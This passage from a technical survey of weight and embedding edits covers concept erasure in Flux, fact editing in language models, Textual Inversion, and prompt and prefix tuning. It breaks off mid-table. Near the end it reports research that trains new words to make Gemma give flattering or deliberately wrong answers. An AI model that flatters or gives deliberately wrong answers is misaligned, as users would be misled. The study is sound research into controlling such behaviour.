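ESD-x and ESD-u depend on a separation between cross-attention layers and other layers that many newer image generators lack. For example, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, an open image generator released in 2024, are diffusion transformers that process text and image vectors together.

The early blocks of Flux use separate matrices for text and image vectors, so a developer could still train only the text matrices, although after the first block these also receive information about the picture. The later blocks use the same matrices for both kinds of vector, so an edit meant for the text also acts directly on image features. This makes it much harder to define an edit that depends only on the prompt.

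Deng and colleagues tested AVCE and eight earlier methods on Flux. A classifier recognized 89.45% of the target objects in the original model's pictures. It recognized 86.24% after erasure with ESD, 75.68% after the best of the other earlier methods, and 16.32% after AVCE. The picture-quality score on ordinary captions was 11.05 for the original model, 12.95 for ESD and 13.92 for AVCE.

ESD's small side effects on Flux mean little, because it hardly erased anything. It may have failed because of the shared attention layers, or because it used settings chosen for Stable Diffusion. Deng and colleagues do not explain how they divided Flux's attention between the text and image parts of their method, or which Flux weights they trained with ESD. A direct test would train only the text matrices in the early blocks, and separately only the image matrices, using the same objective, then compare the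 side effects once both edits had erased the target equally well.

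## The same fact edit applied to different parts of language models

The attention and MLP matrices of a language model receive nearly the same inputs, unlike the layers of Stable Diffusion, so it is hard to predict from structure alone which edit will affect more of the model's behavior. Several research groups have tested this by editing different parts of a model to teach it the same new facts, then checking its responses to reworded prompts, its knowledge of other facts and its general abilities.

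### Early comparisons of attention and MLPs

According to the theory behind ROME, middle-layer MLPs recall facts and later attention only passes them on. If so, editing late attention might change the word that follows a familiar prompt without changing what the model has stored about the subject. Meng and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL by comparing ROME, which edits one middle MLP, with an attention edit they called AttnEdit.

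AttnEdit fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of every head in layer 33, the center of the region where causal tracing had found the strongest effects of attention. It kept each weight within 0.001 of its original value. Meng and colleagues chose this limit because a looser one could have inflated the scores for success and generalization by letting the edit affect other facts.

The attention edit and the ROME edit could both make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome when given the original prompt. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model with the attention edit described a symbol of France and mentioned Paris, while the model with the ROME edit called it the symbol of Rome. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", the attention-edited model continued with "the Eiffel Tower" and the ROME-edited model with St. Peter's Basilica. The ROME edit also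 worked on paraphrases of the original prompt, but the attention edit failed on them.

We can't attribute the difference to attention alone, because the two edits also used different algorithms at different depths. ROME puts random text in front of the prompt when searching for its new value, which helps the edit work in other contexts. AttnEdit didn't do this, and its cap on weight changes may also have kept the edit narrow, as a cap did when Meng and colleagues fine-tuned an MLP in the same model.

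One of Meng and colleagues' examples from GPT-J shows how narrow a capped MLP edit can be. After such an edit placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model still gave directions to the island that involved the Staten Island Railway. After a ROME edit of the same fact, the model described Edinburgh's castle as nearby.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) made a better-controlled comparison in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, applying one algorithm to the same layers. An ordinary fine-tuning update to a weight matrix is computed from two vectors, the matrix's input and the error signal. Their method, MEND, trains small networks to turn these into two new vectors, whose product gives the edit. The training rewards the new answer on a variant of the original prompt and penalizes changes to the model's output on a randomly chosen unrelated input.

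The researchers applied MEND either to the four attention matrices or to the two MLP matrices in the last few layers of each model. Edit success is the average accuracy on the exact prompt and its variants. Side effects are measured as the rise in perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) for the first two models and as the loss of accuracy for the two T5 models.

| Model | Success, attention | Success, MLP | Side effects, attention | Side effects, MLP |
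|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| T5-XL, 2.8 billion | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| T5-XXL, 11 billion | 0.78 | 0.89 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

MEND worked better on MLP layers than on attention layers in all four models, and in GPT-J editing the MLP gave much higher success with a quarter of the side effects. But these results don't show that attention edits are more prompt-specific, because a low success score could mean that the edit failed on the exact prompt, on the variants or on both. The variants were also reworded questions for the T5 models but only the last part of the same passage for the GPT models.

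Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the MLP's advantage may simply come from its size. In GPT-J, each MLP has twice as many weights as the attention layer beside it, which gives the editing networks more ways to make a change that works without damaging the model.

MEND's edits to MLPs could still be both too broad and too narrow. After an edit made Opel the manufacturer of the Astra, a smaller T5 model also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, though it still correctly named Ford for the Mustang. After another edit, the model correctly named the firm that designed the Burj Khalifa, but it named a different company when the question was worded awkwardly. Testing an edited model on random unrelated inputs would rarely reveal mistakes like those about cars.

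### Individual matrices in a medical model

*Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve choices of which matrices to edit in ChatDoctor, a seven-billion-parameter medical model based on Llama. Each edit taught the model an expert's explanation of one medical fact. The paper's method, MedLaSA, adds LoRA adapters to the chosen matrices and uses causal tracing to set the adapters' rank and strength in each layer.

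The table shows ten of the twelve choices. The last two columns give specificity, first on questions about the same medical topic and then on questions with similar wording. All scores are percentages.

| Matrices edited | Reliability | Generalization | Same topic | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 61.16 | 58.24 | 98.48 | 97.82 |
| Key | 59.89 | 57.27 | 98.72 | 98.25 |
| Value | 77.11 | 70.76 | 92.50 | 89.84 |
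| Attention output | 75.81 | 69.55 | 95.02 | 92.16 |
| All four attention matrices | 92.07 | 84.16 | 90.23 | 86.21 |
| MLP up-projection | 82.62 | 76.30 | 96.47 | 93.40 |
| MLP gate | 80.78 | 74.73 | 97.38 | 94.57 |
| MLP down-projection | 80.73 | 74.88 | 94.09 | 91.03 |
| All three MLP matrices | 96.47 | 90.93 | 91.89 | 87.31 |
| All seven matrices | 98.70 | 94.63 | 87.66 | 82.10 |

Editing all four attention matrices instead of the query matrix alone raised reliability from 61.16% to 92.07% and lowered specificity on the same topic from 98.48% to 90.23%. The query edit changed few other answers partly because the model learned so little from it. Even the 61.16% may overstate what the model learned, because the score counts matching tokens, and the unedited model could probably have predicted some of the tokens in a long explanation.

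Editing the three MLP matrices together scored higher in every column than editing the four attention matrices. This comparison is more informative than the one with the query matrix, because the MLP edit was both more successful and more specific. At equal rank, the MLP adapters would have about 38% more trainable parameters, but that probably isn't the main reason they scored higher. When Xu and colleagues varied MedLaSA's overall rank setting, the scores hardly changed unless the rank was very small.

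Adapter strength had a larger effect. Increasing it improved reliability and generalization but reduced specificity. A difference in strength alone should therefore improve some scores and worsen others, but the results here did not show this tradeoff.

However, the specificity advantage did not appear in another experiment in the same paper, in which Xu and colleagues kept only the MLP adapters or only the attention adapters from the full method. The MLP adapters gave 97.41% reliability and 93.04% generalization, compared with 92.94% and 85.11% for the attention adapters. But specificity was nearly equal, at 88.47% for MLP and 88.18% for attention on the same topic, and 83.82% and 84.17% on similar wording. The evidence that MLP edits taught the new explanations better is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did less damage.

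MedLaSA also differs from a fixed edit to a model's weights because it changes the strength of its adapters for each input, to try to weaken their effect on unrelated questions. Some of the specificity in the table may come from this adjustment, and the same adapters could affect more unrelated questions if a developer merged them permanently into the model.

### One layer at a time in three models

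Yang and colleagues varied both component and depth in a much larger experiment. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, they trained one layer at a time, updating the whole layer, its attention, its MLP, only the up-projection, or only the down-projection. Llama has 32 layers, so these five options produced 160 edited versions of that model alone.

Each version learned 1,000 facts from zsRE, a set of questions for which earlier researchers had replaced the true answers with false ones. Training cycled through all the facts repeatedly. Yang and colleagues then tested the original questions, rewordings of them, and three general tasks: school mathematics, multiple-choice exams and translation. The edited models had to write their own answers, whereas many editing studies use an easier test that gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer when it predicts the next one.

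| Measure | Components that did best | Layers that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Nearly all, with the down-projection the most stable | Nearly all |
| Generalization | Whole layers and whole MLPs | Early layers, such as 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around 20 to 25 |
| General ability | Up-projection or down-projection alone | Later layers, with another peak in early ones |

Edits at nearly every site were almost perfectly reliable. A single attention layer or a single MLP matrix could memorize the facts, although reliability dropped at some layers when training covered either the whole layer, its attention or its MLP. This suggests that an edit doesn't have to be made where the model originally stored the fact.

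Attention succeeded here, but in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only the attention matrices taught a model almost none of the new facts. They used a smaller model, eight times as many new facts, and different training settings, so their result probably reflects slow learning under those conditions rather than a general inability of attention to store facts.

The sites differed more in their effects beyond the original questions. Training a whole MLP carried over to reworded questions better than training only its up-projection or down-projection. Yang and colleagues suggest that changing more parameters may make memorization more robust. In Llama 3 8B, a whole MLP has about 176 million weights, three times as many as either of these matrices, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage comes from the number of weights trained or from which matrices they are in.

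General ability showed the opposite pattern, and edits to a single MLP matrix preserved it best. They may have done better than edits to whole MLPs or whole layers because they change fewer weights, but size doesn't obviously explain why they did better than edits to attention. Each MLP matrix in Llama has about 59 million weights, while a whole attention layer has about 42 million because many of its heads share keys and values.

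### The selected sites

Yang and colleagues prioritized general ability when choosing a site for each model. They argued that a developer can improve generalization by adding reworded examples to the training data, which contained only one question and answer per fact. The sites they chose therefore aren't the ones with the broadest edits. The table shows how the chosen sites performed after 3,000 zsRE edits, with general ability averaged over five tasks.

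| Model | Chosen site | Reliability | Generalization | General ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Down-projection, layer 22 | 98.97% | 75.83% | 57.26% | 57.04% |
| Mistral 7B | Whole of layer 23 | 98.93% | 49.57% | 44.82% | 42.73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Down-projection, layer 6 | 98.87% | 74.37% | 58.52% | 59.07% |

In an April 2026 conference presentation, Yang and colleagues recommended editing MLPs in the middle to late layers. Only Llama's chosen site fits this advice closely, since Mistral's includes attention and Qwen's is in an early layer. Later layers also worked well in Qwen, so the recommendation is a reasonable starting point when a search would take too much compute. However, following it won't always lead to the best site.

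They tested two such shortcuts on larger Qwen models. One kept the edit in the down-projection of layer 6, and the other moved it to the same relative depth, such as layer 19 in the 80-layer model. These were the results for 1,000 facts:

| Model | Generalization, layer 6 | Generalization, same relative depth | General ability, layer 6 | General ability, same relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
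| 14 billion parameters | 78.8% | 77.9% | 61.62% | 61.12% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 68.2% | 60.27% | 64.72% |
| 72 billion | 65.3% | 68.3% | 63.64% | 63.87% |

Moving the edit to a different depth changed generalization by no more than three points in these models. Depth most affected general ability in the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 63.72% before editing. Model size affected generalization more than depth did. Generalization was 83.4% in the seven-billion-parameter model and fell steadily in the larger ones.

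### What general ability leaves out

In the site experiment, Yang and colleagues used general tasks instead of the usual specificity test, which checks whether unrelated answers stay the same after a fact edit. They considered general tasks a more direct and rigorous check for damage to other knowledge and abilities. These tasks can show that a model has lost the ability to do arithmetic or translate German, but they include few questions about facts closely related to the edited one.

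An edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome could also make it place the Louvre there without changing its scores in mathematics and translation. Scores on such general tasks therefore don't show whether the better generalization from training a whole MLP comes with more spillover onto similar subjects.

Batch size, the number of examples that contribute to each update, also affected general-task performance and generalization, even when the edited site stayed the same. With a batch size of one, Llama averaged 39.3% on the general tasks after fine-tuning of a single MLP, compared with 49.9% after editing with AdaLoRA, an adapter method. Larger batches raised the single-MLP method's score above AdaLoRA's but slightly reduced its generalization. Which site appears better can therefore depend on how a study trains the model.

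Training several layers or the entire model produced poor results and damaged general ability, so Yang and colleagues left those options out of the main comparison. Their finding that larger components generalized better therefore applies within a single layer and doesn't imply that generalization keeps improving as an edit covers more of the model.

### Why a memorized fact can stay tied to its wording

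An edit can be highly reliable but extremely narrow. When Yang and colleagues edited 3,000 facts from CounterFact at the site chosen for Qwen, reliability was 99.73% but generalization was only 11.77%. The generalization prompts often repeated the original question exactly, with only irrelevant text added before it. For example, one test put an unrelated name and a number before a question about which sport Dave Winfield played.

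Editing the same site in the same model had reached 74.37% generalization on rewordings from zsRE. MEMIT, which puts random text before its training prompts, reached only 68.37% reliability on CounterFact but 40.90% generalization. Much of the failure with irrelevant text may therefore come from the training examples, and a developer might fix it without editing a different site.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, studied how a model retrieves newly learned facts. They fine-tuned four language models on invented relationships between actors and films, then ran each original model with some of its weights replaced by fine-tuned ones. Unlike causal tracing, which replaces activations, this method replaces weights. The replacement could vary by token; for example, the model might use fine-tuned weights for an actor's name and original weights for everything else.

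A model can use what it learned at two important places in a sentence such as "Zendaya co-starred with Timothée Chalamet". As it processes "Zendaya", it can add information about the co-star to the name's representation, which Nief and colleagues call enrichment. Just before predicting "Timothée", it can use the text so far to retrieve the co-star, which they call recall.

Using fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else left accuracy close to zero. Either place alone was sometimes enough, depending on the model and sentence. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens, which is more lenient than grading complete generated answers.

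The researchers then looked more closely at recall using a known weakness of language models. A model trained on sentences in which Werner Herzog stars with Nicolas Cage usually doesn't learn to answer who Nicolas Cage stars with. One model learned the relationships in one direction and another learned them in both, so the first was familiar with the type of sentence but not the reversed fact.

Nief and colleagues transferred weights from the second model to the first at the last token. The attention output matrices and the MLPs in the last quarter of the network restored most of the missing ability in Gemma and Llama. The query, key and value matrices mattered little in this test because both models had already learned the form of the sentence. When the researchers started from the original model instead, recall also required attention weights trained on that form.

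A model's recall can depend on both the fact itself and the model's familiarity with the type of sentence. This is one possible explanation for edits that work only with certain prompts. A change in early layers can affect the subject's representation before the model has processed the rest of the question, so it can influence the answers to many different questions. A change confined to late layers has less chance to do this and may act mainly after the model has combined the subject with the wording.

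The difference between ROME and AttnEdit fits this explanation, as does the strong generalization that Yang and colleagues found in early layers. The smaller peak around layers 20 to 25 is harder to explain this way. Nief and colleagues also swapped weights after fine-tuning, so they did not test what a model learns when training can change only one of these sites.

The balance between enrichment and recall seems to vary between models. Recall was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia than in Gemma and Llama 3. Meng and colleagues' attention edit used GPT-2 XL, so its failure on paraphrases may not predict how a similar edit would work in a newer model. In a smaller test with Wikipedia articles about recent films, the same two places accounted for most of Gemma's new knowledge, although each was less effective alone than with the invented data.

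### Facts that a model can recall but not use

Using a fact in a longer chain of reasoning is harder than answering a paraphrased question about it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* that models often failed to do this. They taught models separate biomedical facts, such as that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then asked which drug targets a protein that embryos express.

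Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 1,000 facts, using LoRA adapters on every attention and MLP matrix in every layer. Averaged over five runs, the model recalled 99.5% of the facts but correctly answered only 10.2% of the two-step questions. The new facts therefore rarely carried over to those questions, even though the adapters covered almost the entire network.

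Self-patching tests whether the missing information was somewhere in the model. While the model processes a two-step question, the procedure copies its representation of the first subject from one layer to another and lets it continue. This was repeated for every pair of layers, and a question counted as recovered if any pair produced the right answer. In one run with Qwen2.5 3B, self-patching raised accuracy from 11.4% to 54.2%.

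The most effective changes moved representations from early or late layers into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had stored the facts outside the layers where the model needed them for multi-step reasoning. Once the model could answer the training questions, little error remained to drive further changes, so the facts often stayed where fine-tuning had first stored them.

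Part of the improvement from self-patching may come from trying so many combinations. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers, so there are 1,296 possible pairs of source and target layers. As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted the representation of an unrelated subject, which raised accuracy to 18.4%. But they inserted it only into the layer it came from, so the control had 36 chances to succeed on each question and doesn't fully account for lucky changes.

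They provided stronger evidence by changing the training instead. For Qwen2.5 3B, they added a penalty for the difference between the subject's representation in layer 18 and its representation in layer 27:

$$\frac{\lVert h^{(18)}-h^{(27)}\rVert^2}{\lVert h^{(27)}\rVert^2}$$

The training adjusted only the middle representation, at layer 18, pulling it toward the later one. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7%, with no patching when the model answered. Recall of the individual facts fell only from 99.5% to 97.8%. Applying the same penalty to the tokens just before the subject gave no improvement.

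The adapters were in the same places with and without the penalty, so the change in training objective almost doubled this kind of generalization. The benefit was smaller in the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 15.7%. Even with the penalty, both models failed most of the two-step questions.

Full fine-tuning did not consistently solve the problem either. When Dai and colleagues taught the models the facts for one question at a time, Qwen2.5 3B answered 61% of the two-step questions after full fine-tuning and 32% after training with LoRA. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 32% and 30%. The researchers used the same learning rate for both methods, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage, since it usually needs a higher one. Llama recalled the individual facts perfectly after both kinds of training, so changing all its weights was not enough to let it use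 those facts in a new question.

### Editing attention and MLPs together

Researchers have also proposed editing MLP and attention weights together, because changing one may leave old information in the other. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used causal tracing on Qwen2.5 7B and found strong effects from attention in roughly the first five layers and from MLPs in the middle layers. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, therefore applies a MEMIT-style calculation to both the MLP down-projection and the attention output matrix.

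It divides the update according to the components' shares of the total tracing effect. If α is attention's share, the two changes are

$$W'_{MLP}=W_{MLP}+(1-\alpha)D_{MLP}, \qquad W'_{attention}=W_{attention}+\alpha D_{attention}$$

where each *D* is the change that the method would make to that matrix at full strength. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.3 for Qwen and 0.1 for Mistral, so most of the update still went to the MLPs.

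The comparison with MEMIT shows how much the combined edit added. These figures are for batches of 500 edits. Portability covers related questions that go beyond rewording.

| Model and dataset | Method | Reliability | Portability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, zsRE | MEMIT | 91.06% | 54.74% | 32.53% |
| | IntAttn-Edit | 92.10% | 56.32% | 34.44% |
| Mistral 7B, zsRE | MEMIT | 83.58% | 54.22% | 32.76% |
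| | IntAttn-Edit | 86.15% | 55.42% | 34.40% |
| Mistral 7B, WikiData counterfact | MEMIT | 72.16% | 43.12% | 32.75% |
| | IntAttn-Edit | 77.81% | 45.96% | 35.93% |

The combined edit did better on all three measures, so its higher success didn't come simply from causing more damage. However, most of the improvements were between one and three points, and specificity remained poor with both methods. These results modestly support changing both components, but they provide little evidence about paraphrases because Liu and colleagues didn't report a separate paraphrase score.

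It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from editing attention. IntAttn-Edit reduced the MLP update by 10% in Mistral and 30% in Qwen, and a smaller update could by itself improve specificity. Liu and colleagues compared different values of α, including edits to only one component, but did not test the same reduced MLP update with attention unchanged. They also used causal tracing to choose the layers and set α, although Hase and colleagues had found that tracing poorly predicts where edits work.

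The tests of α suggest that editing attention works better as a supplement than as a replacement. Moderate values gave the best balance. Giving attention a larger share slightly improved specificity but reduced reliability and portability. This could mean that the attention edits were narrower, but less effective edits would produce the same pattern.

Combining attention and MLP edits had less favorable results in MedLaSA. When Xu and colleagues added attention adapters to a set that already covered the MLP, generalization rose from 90.93% to 94.63%, but specificity fell from 91.89% to 87.66% on the same topic and from 87.31% to 82.10% on similar wording. MedLaSA added attention without reducing the MLP's share of the change, while IntAttn-Edit divided the update between them. Whether a combined edit is broader than an MLP edit may therefore depend on how strongly each component changes,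 even when the same matrices are edited.

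## Experiments that train only embeddings

Training only embeddings is the most restricted kind of edit, since it leaves every weight matrix unchanged. The edit consists of one or more new input vectors, so a developer can tell from the input text alone whether it will have an effect.

A developer can add a new word to the vocabulary and train only its vector, so the model processes every prompt without that word exactly as before. Retraining an existing word's vector, as "Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" did in its embedding edits, also affects people who use the word without knowing about the edit. A developer can also train vectors that belong to no word, which affect every prompt they are placed in front of.

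### A new word for an image generator

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced Textual Inversion, which teaches an image generator a new object or style from three to five pictures. The user chooses a placeholder word, written *S*\*, and training searches for the vector *v*\* that best helps the model remove noise from those pictures:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_v(y)) \big\rVert^2$$

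Here ε is the noise added to a picture, *x*ₜ is the noisy picture, and *y* is a neutral prompt such as "A photo of *S*\*". The text encoder turns this prompt into *c*ᵥ(*y*), using *v* as the vector for *S*\*. Both the encoder and the denoising network ε_θ stay fixed. The search for *v* starts from the vector of an ordinary word, such as "cat", and runs for 5,000 steps. The user can then put the new word in other prompts, such as "an oil painting of *S*\*".

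Gal and colleagues found a tradeoff between how closely pictures resembled the subject and how well they matched the rest of the prompt. Settings that let the new word's vector move far from those of ordinary words, such as a higher learning rate, captured the subject better but made the pictures follow additions like "on the moon" less closely. A user study with 1,200 responses showed the same pattern. The learning rate can therefore change how strongly a new word dominates a prompt without changing which prompts contain the word.

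They also trained a new word as an alternative to "doctor" on a small, diverse set of pictures, and images generated with it showed doctors of more varied apparent gender and ethnicity. Users have to choose the new word over "doctor" to get this effect, whereas overwriting the original vector for "doctor" would have applied the change automatically.

### Training other weights as well

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, introduced Custom Diffusion, which trains a new word's vector together with the key and value matrices of cross-attention. They compared it with Textual Inversion and with two methods that train the whole denoising network: a variant of their own method, and *DreamBooth* (2022), which ties the subject to a rare existing word.

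| Method | Match to prompt | Likeness to subject | Distance from real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.670 | 0.827 | 22.27 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.795 | 0.775 | 20.96 |
| Custom Diffusion, whole network | 0.795 | 0.748 | 19.27 |
| DreamBooth | 0.781 | 0.776 | 32.53 |

The last column compares generated pictures of similar subjects with real ones, and lower scores are better. Textual Inversion has the same score as the original model because it changes none of the weights.

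Textual Inversion scored highest on likeness, but Kumari and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because its pictures resembled the training pictures at the expense of matching the prompt. In paired comparisons, people preferred Custom Diffusion to Textual Inversion 72.6% of the time for matching the prompt, but only 51.6% for likeness.

*DreamBooth* reports that training the whole network clearly beat Textual Inversion on likeness to the subject and match to the prompt, including in a user study. *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) says that training only a word's embedding often produces images less faithful to the subject, so it also trains cross-attention. The studies may disagree about likeness because they measured it differently. Kumari's team used CLIP, which Gal and colleagues warn is less sensitive to exact shape, while *DreamBooth* also used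 a second image-comparison network. The studies agree that images match the rest of the prompt less well when only the embedding is trained.

The extra training data affected the scores in the last column more than whether training covered cross-attention or the whole network. The whole-network version of Custom Diffusion had the best score, while DreamBooth, which also trains the whole network, had a poor one. Both versions of Custom Diffusion trained on 200 additional real pictures with captions similar to the target's, whereas DreamBooth used pictures generated by the model itself. When Kumari and colleagues left the extra pictures out of ordinary Custom Diffusion, its score rose to 32.64, and when they used generated ones it rose to 34.70.

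Without the real pictures, teaching the model "moongate", a circular garden gate, also made it draw moongates when asked for "a moon". Training only the new word's vector can't cause this, because the prompt "a moon" doesn't contain the new word. When the cross-attention matrices are also trained, the new word's starting vector affects how much the images for other prompts change. Starting from random values instead of a rare word's vector made the images for ordinary prompts such as "a dog" look more like the user's own dog.

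In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) tested for damage much further from the subject. They used DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion to teach each model one of ten subjects from five pictures. They then ran 10,000 prompts written by ordinary users through the original and edited models, starting from the same random noise. After DreamBooth, almost every prompt gave a somewhat different picture, although most of the prompts had nothing to do with the new subject. Some pictures no longer matched their prompts at all.

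Laria and colleagues also used the models as classifiers, by checking which class name best helped a model remove noise from a photograph. DreamBooth lowered average accuracy by more than 4% on each of four datasets, and accuracy on some individual classes by more than 60%. One edited model misclassified vacuum cleaners as microwaves, drills or laptops. They note that a method that left the model unaltered would produce pictures identical to the original model's. Textual Inversion trains only the new word's embedding, so it would produce the same pictures as before for any prompt without that word, even if the word badly disrupted prompts that contain it.

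### Trained vectors in front of every prompt

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put extra vectors before the embeddings of the user's text in a language model's input and trained only those vectors. They usually used 100 vectors, which amounts to about 410,000 trainable numbers in the largest version of T5, a model with 11 billion parameters.

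On a standard set of eight language tasks, prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning in small models but matched it in the largest one. The largest model also did well with a single trained vector, so a very small change to the input can be enough to make a large model perform a task.

Lester and colleagues trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on six other question-answering datasets to see how far the learned behavior carried over. The scores measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

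| Test data | Source of the text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical papers | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| RACE | School exams | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 |

Lester and colleagues conclude that freezing the model makes it less likely to pick up quirks of the training data, and that this helps most when the new domain is very different. The results give only limited support for this. Prompt tuning was ahead by an average of 2.0 points across the six new datasets, but behind by 0.1 without TextbookQA. It also did worse on film plots, which are quite different from Wikipedia articles.

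A second test gave similarly mixed results. Lester and colleagues trained models to recognize duplicate questions on the website Quora, then tested whether they could recognize paraphrases from news articles. Prompt tuning reached 76.3% accuracy and full fine-tuning 73.1%. When the models were trained on the news paraphrases and tested on the Quora questions, prompt tuning reached 75.4% and full fine-tuning 74.9%.

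In these tests, skills learned by training only a few input vectors extended to text unlike the training data. The tests don't show whether a model could still do unrelated tasks with the question-answering vectors in place, though removing the vectors restores the original model completely.

### What a prefix can and can't do to attention

Prefix-tuning (*Prefix-Tuning*, 2021) places trained vectors in front of the text at every layer instead of only at the input. It can do anything prompt tuning can, so its limits also apply to prompt tuning. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives one of these limits from the formula for attention.

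Let *x*ᵢ be the representation of token *i*, and let *H* combine the query and key matrices. Leaving out a scale factor, token *i* gives token *j* the attention

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^{T}Hx_j)}{\sum_r \exp(x_i^{T}Hx_r)}$$

Adding one prefix vector *s* adds the term exp(*x*ᵢᵀ*Hs*) to the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. If αᵢ is the share of attention that token *i* now gives to the prefix, its attention to each content token becomes

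$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij}$$

Suppose a token originally gives three content tokens 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention, and the prefix takes half of the total. The content tokens then receive 30%, 15% and 5%. The first still receives twice as much as the second, and no choice of prefix can change that ratio in this layer.

Let *t*ᵢ be the attention layer's original output for token *i*. With the prefix, the output becomes

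$$t'_i = \alpha_i W_V s + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

The prefix adds the fixed vector *W*ᵥ*s* and shrinks the original output. The text determines only how much of that vector the layer adds. A longer prefix lets the layer add vectors in more directions, at most one for each prefix vector.

This result assumes that the content tokens enter the layer with their original representations, which is guaranteed only in the first layer. Later layers receive altered outputs, so their attention can change. Petrov and colleagues analyzed two attention layers with nothing between them. Writing μ for *W*ᵥ*s* and *H* now for the second layer's matrix, the second layer scores token *j* for token *i* as

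$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^{T}H\mu + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^{T}H\mu + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^{T}Ht_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^{T}Ht_j$$

Only the last term directly compares the two tokens' original content, and the prefix can only rescale that term. Full fine-tuning can change *H*, and therefore how the layer compares the tokens' content.

Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning reached 0%. The original model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

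Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the necessary skills. One deeper model had learned to sort in ascending order and to add one to each digit. Training a prefix got it to do the two together with 93% accuracy, but reached only 1% on a new counting task. In a smaller model, a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the MLPs learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%, so the difference came from where the parameters were.

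Other research also suggests that input vectors have limits that weight changes don't. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs small datasets that a single-layer transformer cannot memorize with any trained prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as a predictor that uses its input to infer which kind of pretraining task it faces. A prompt can supply evidence about the task, but some target tasks require changing the weights.

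It is less clear how much these limits matter in large language models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes substantially changed attention patterns in such models, especially when the prefix was long compared with the input. Prefix-tuning still performed badly in these models, so the paper concludes that fixed attention patterns are not the reason. These findings don't contradict the algebra, because a prefix can reduce the attention given to all the text and alter later layers without changing the ratios of attention between text tokens in the first layer.

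The frozen weights also affect what a prefix can do. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer that in effect holds a lookup table, so a single trained vector can specify any mapping from one input token to one output token. Ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce such a model. Their later paper, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), extends the theory of what prefixes can do.

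### A new word for a behavior

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model from Google, new words for kinds of answer, such as flattering or deliberately wrong ones. They trained one new embedding per behavior on 2,100 examples. Each example ended with a request such as "Give me a *S*\* answer", where *S*\* stands for the new word. Training favored responses that showed the behavior over the model's usual responses. They added the words only to the model's input vocabulary, so it could not generate them.

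Hewitt and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behavior and the training examples each word closed. Flattery scores averaged 1.6 out of 10 in the model's usual answers and 8.5 in the examples. The flattery word closed 103% of that gap, the refusal word closed 95% of its gap, and the word for long answers closed only 36%. The average over seven behaviors was 92%. The words had no effect on prompts that left them out, whereas a steering vector acts on the model's activations regardless of the prompt.

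The effect of the trained words also depended on how the request was phrased. The table shows the average share of the gap closed for five behaviors after training with one phrasing or with several.

| Request | Trained on one phrasing | Trained on several |
|---|---|---|
| The original phrasing | 101% | 94% |
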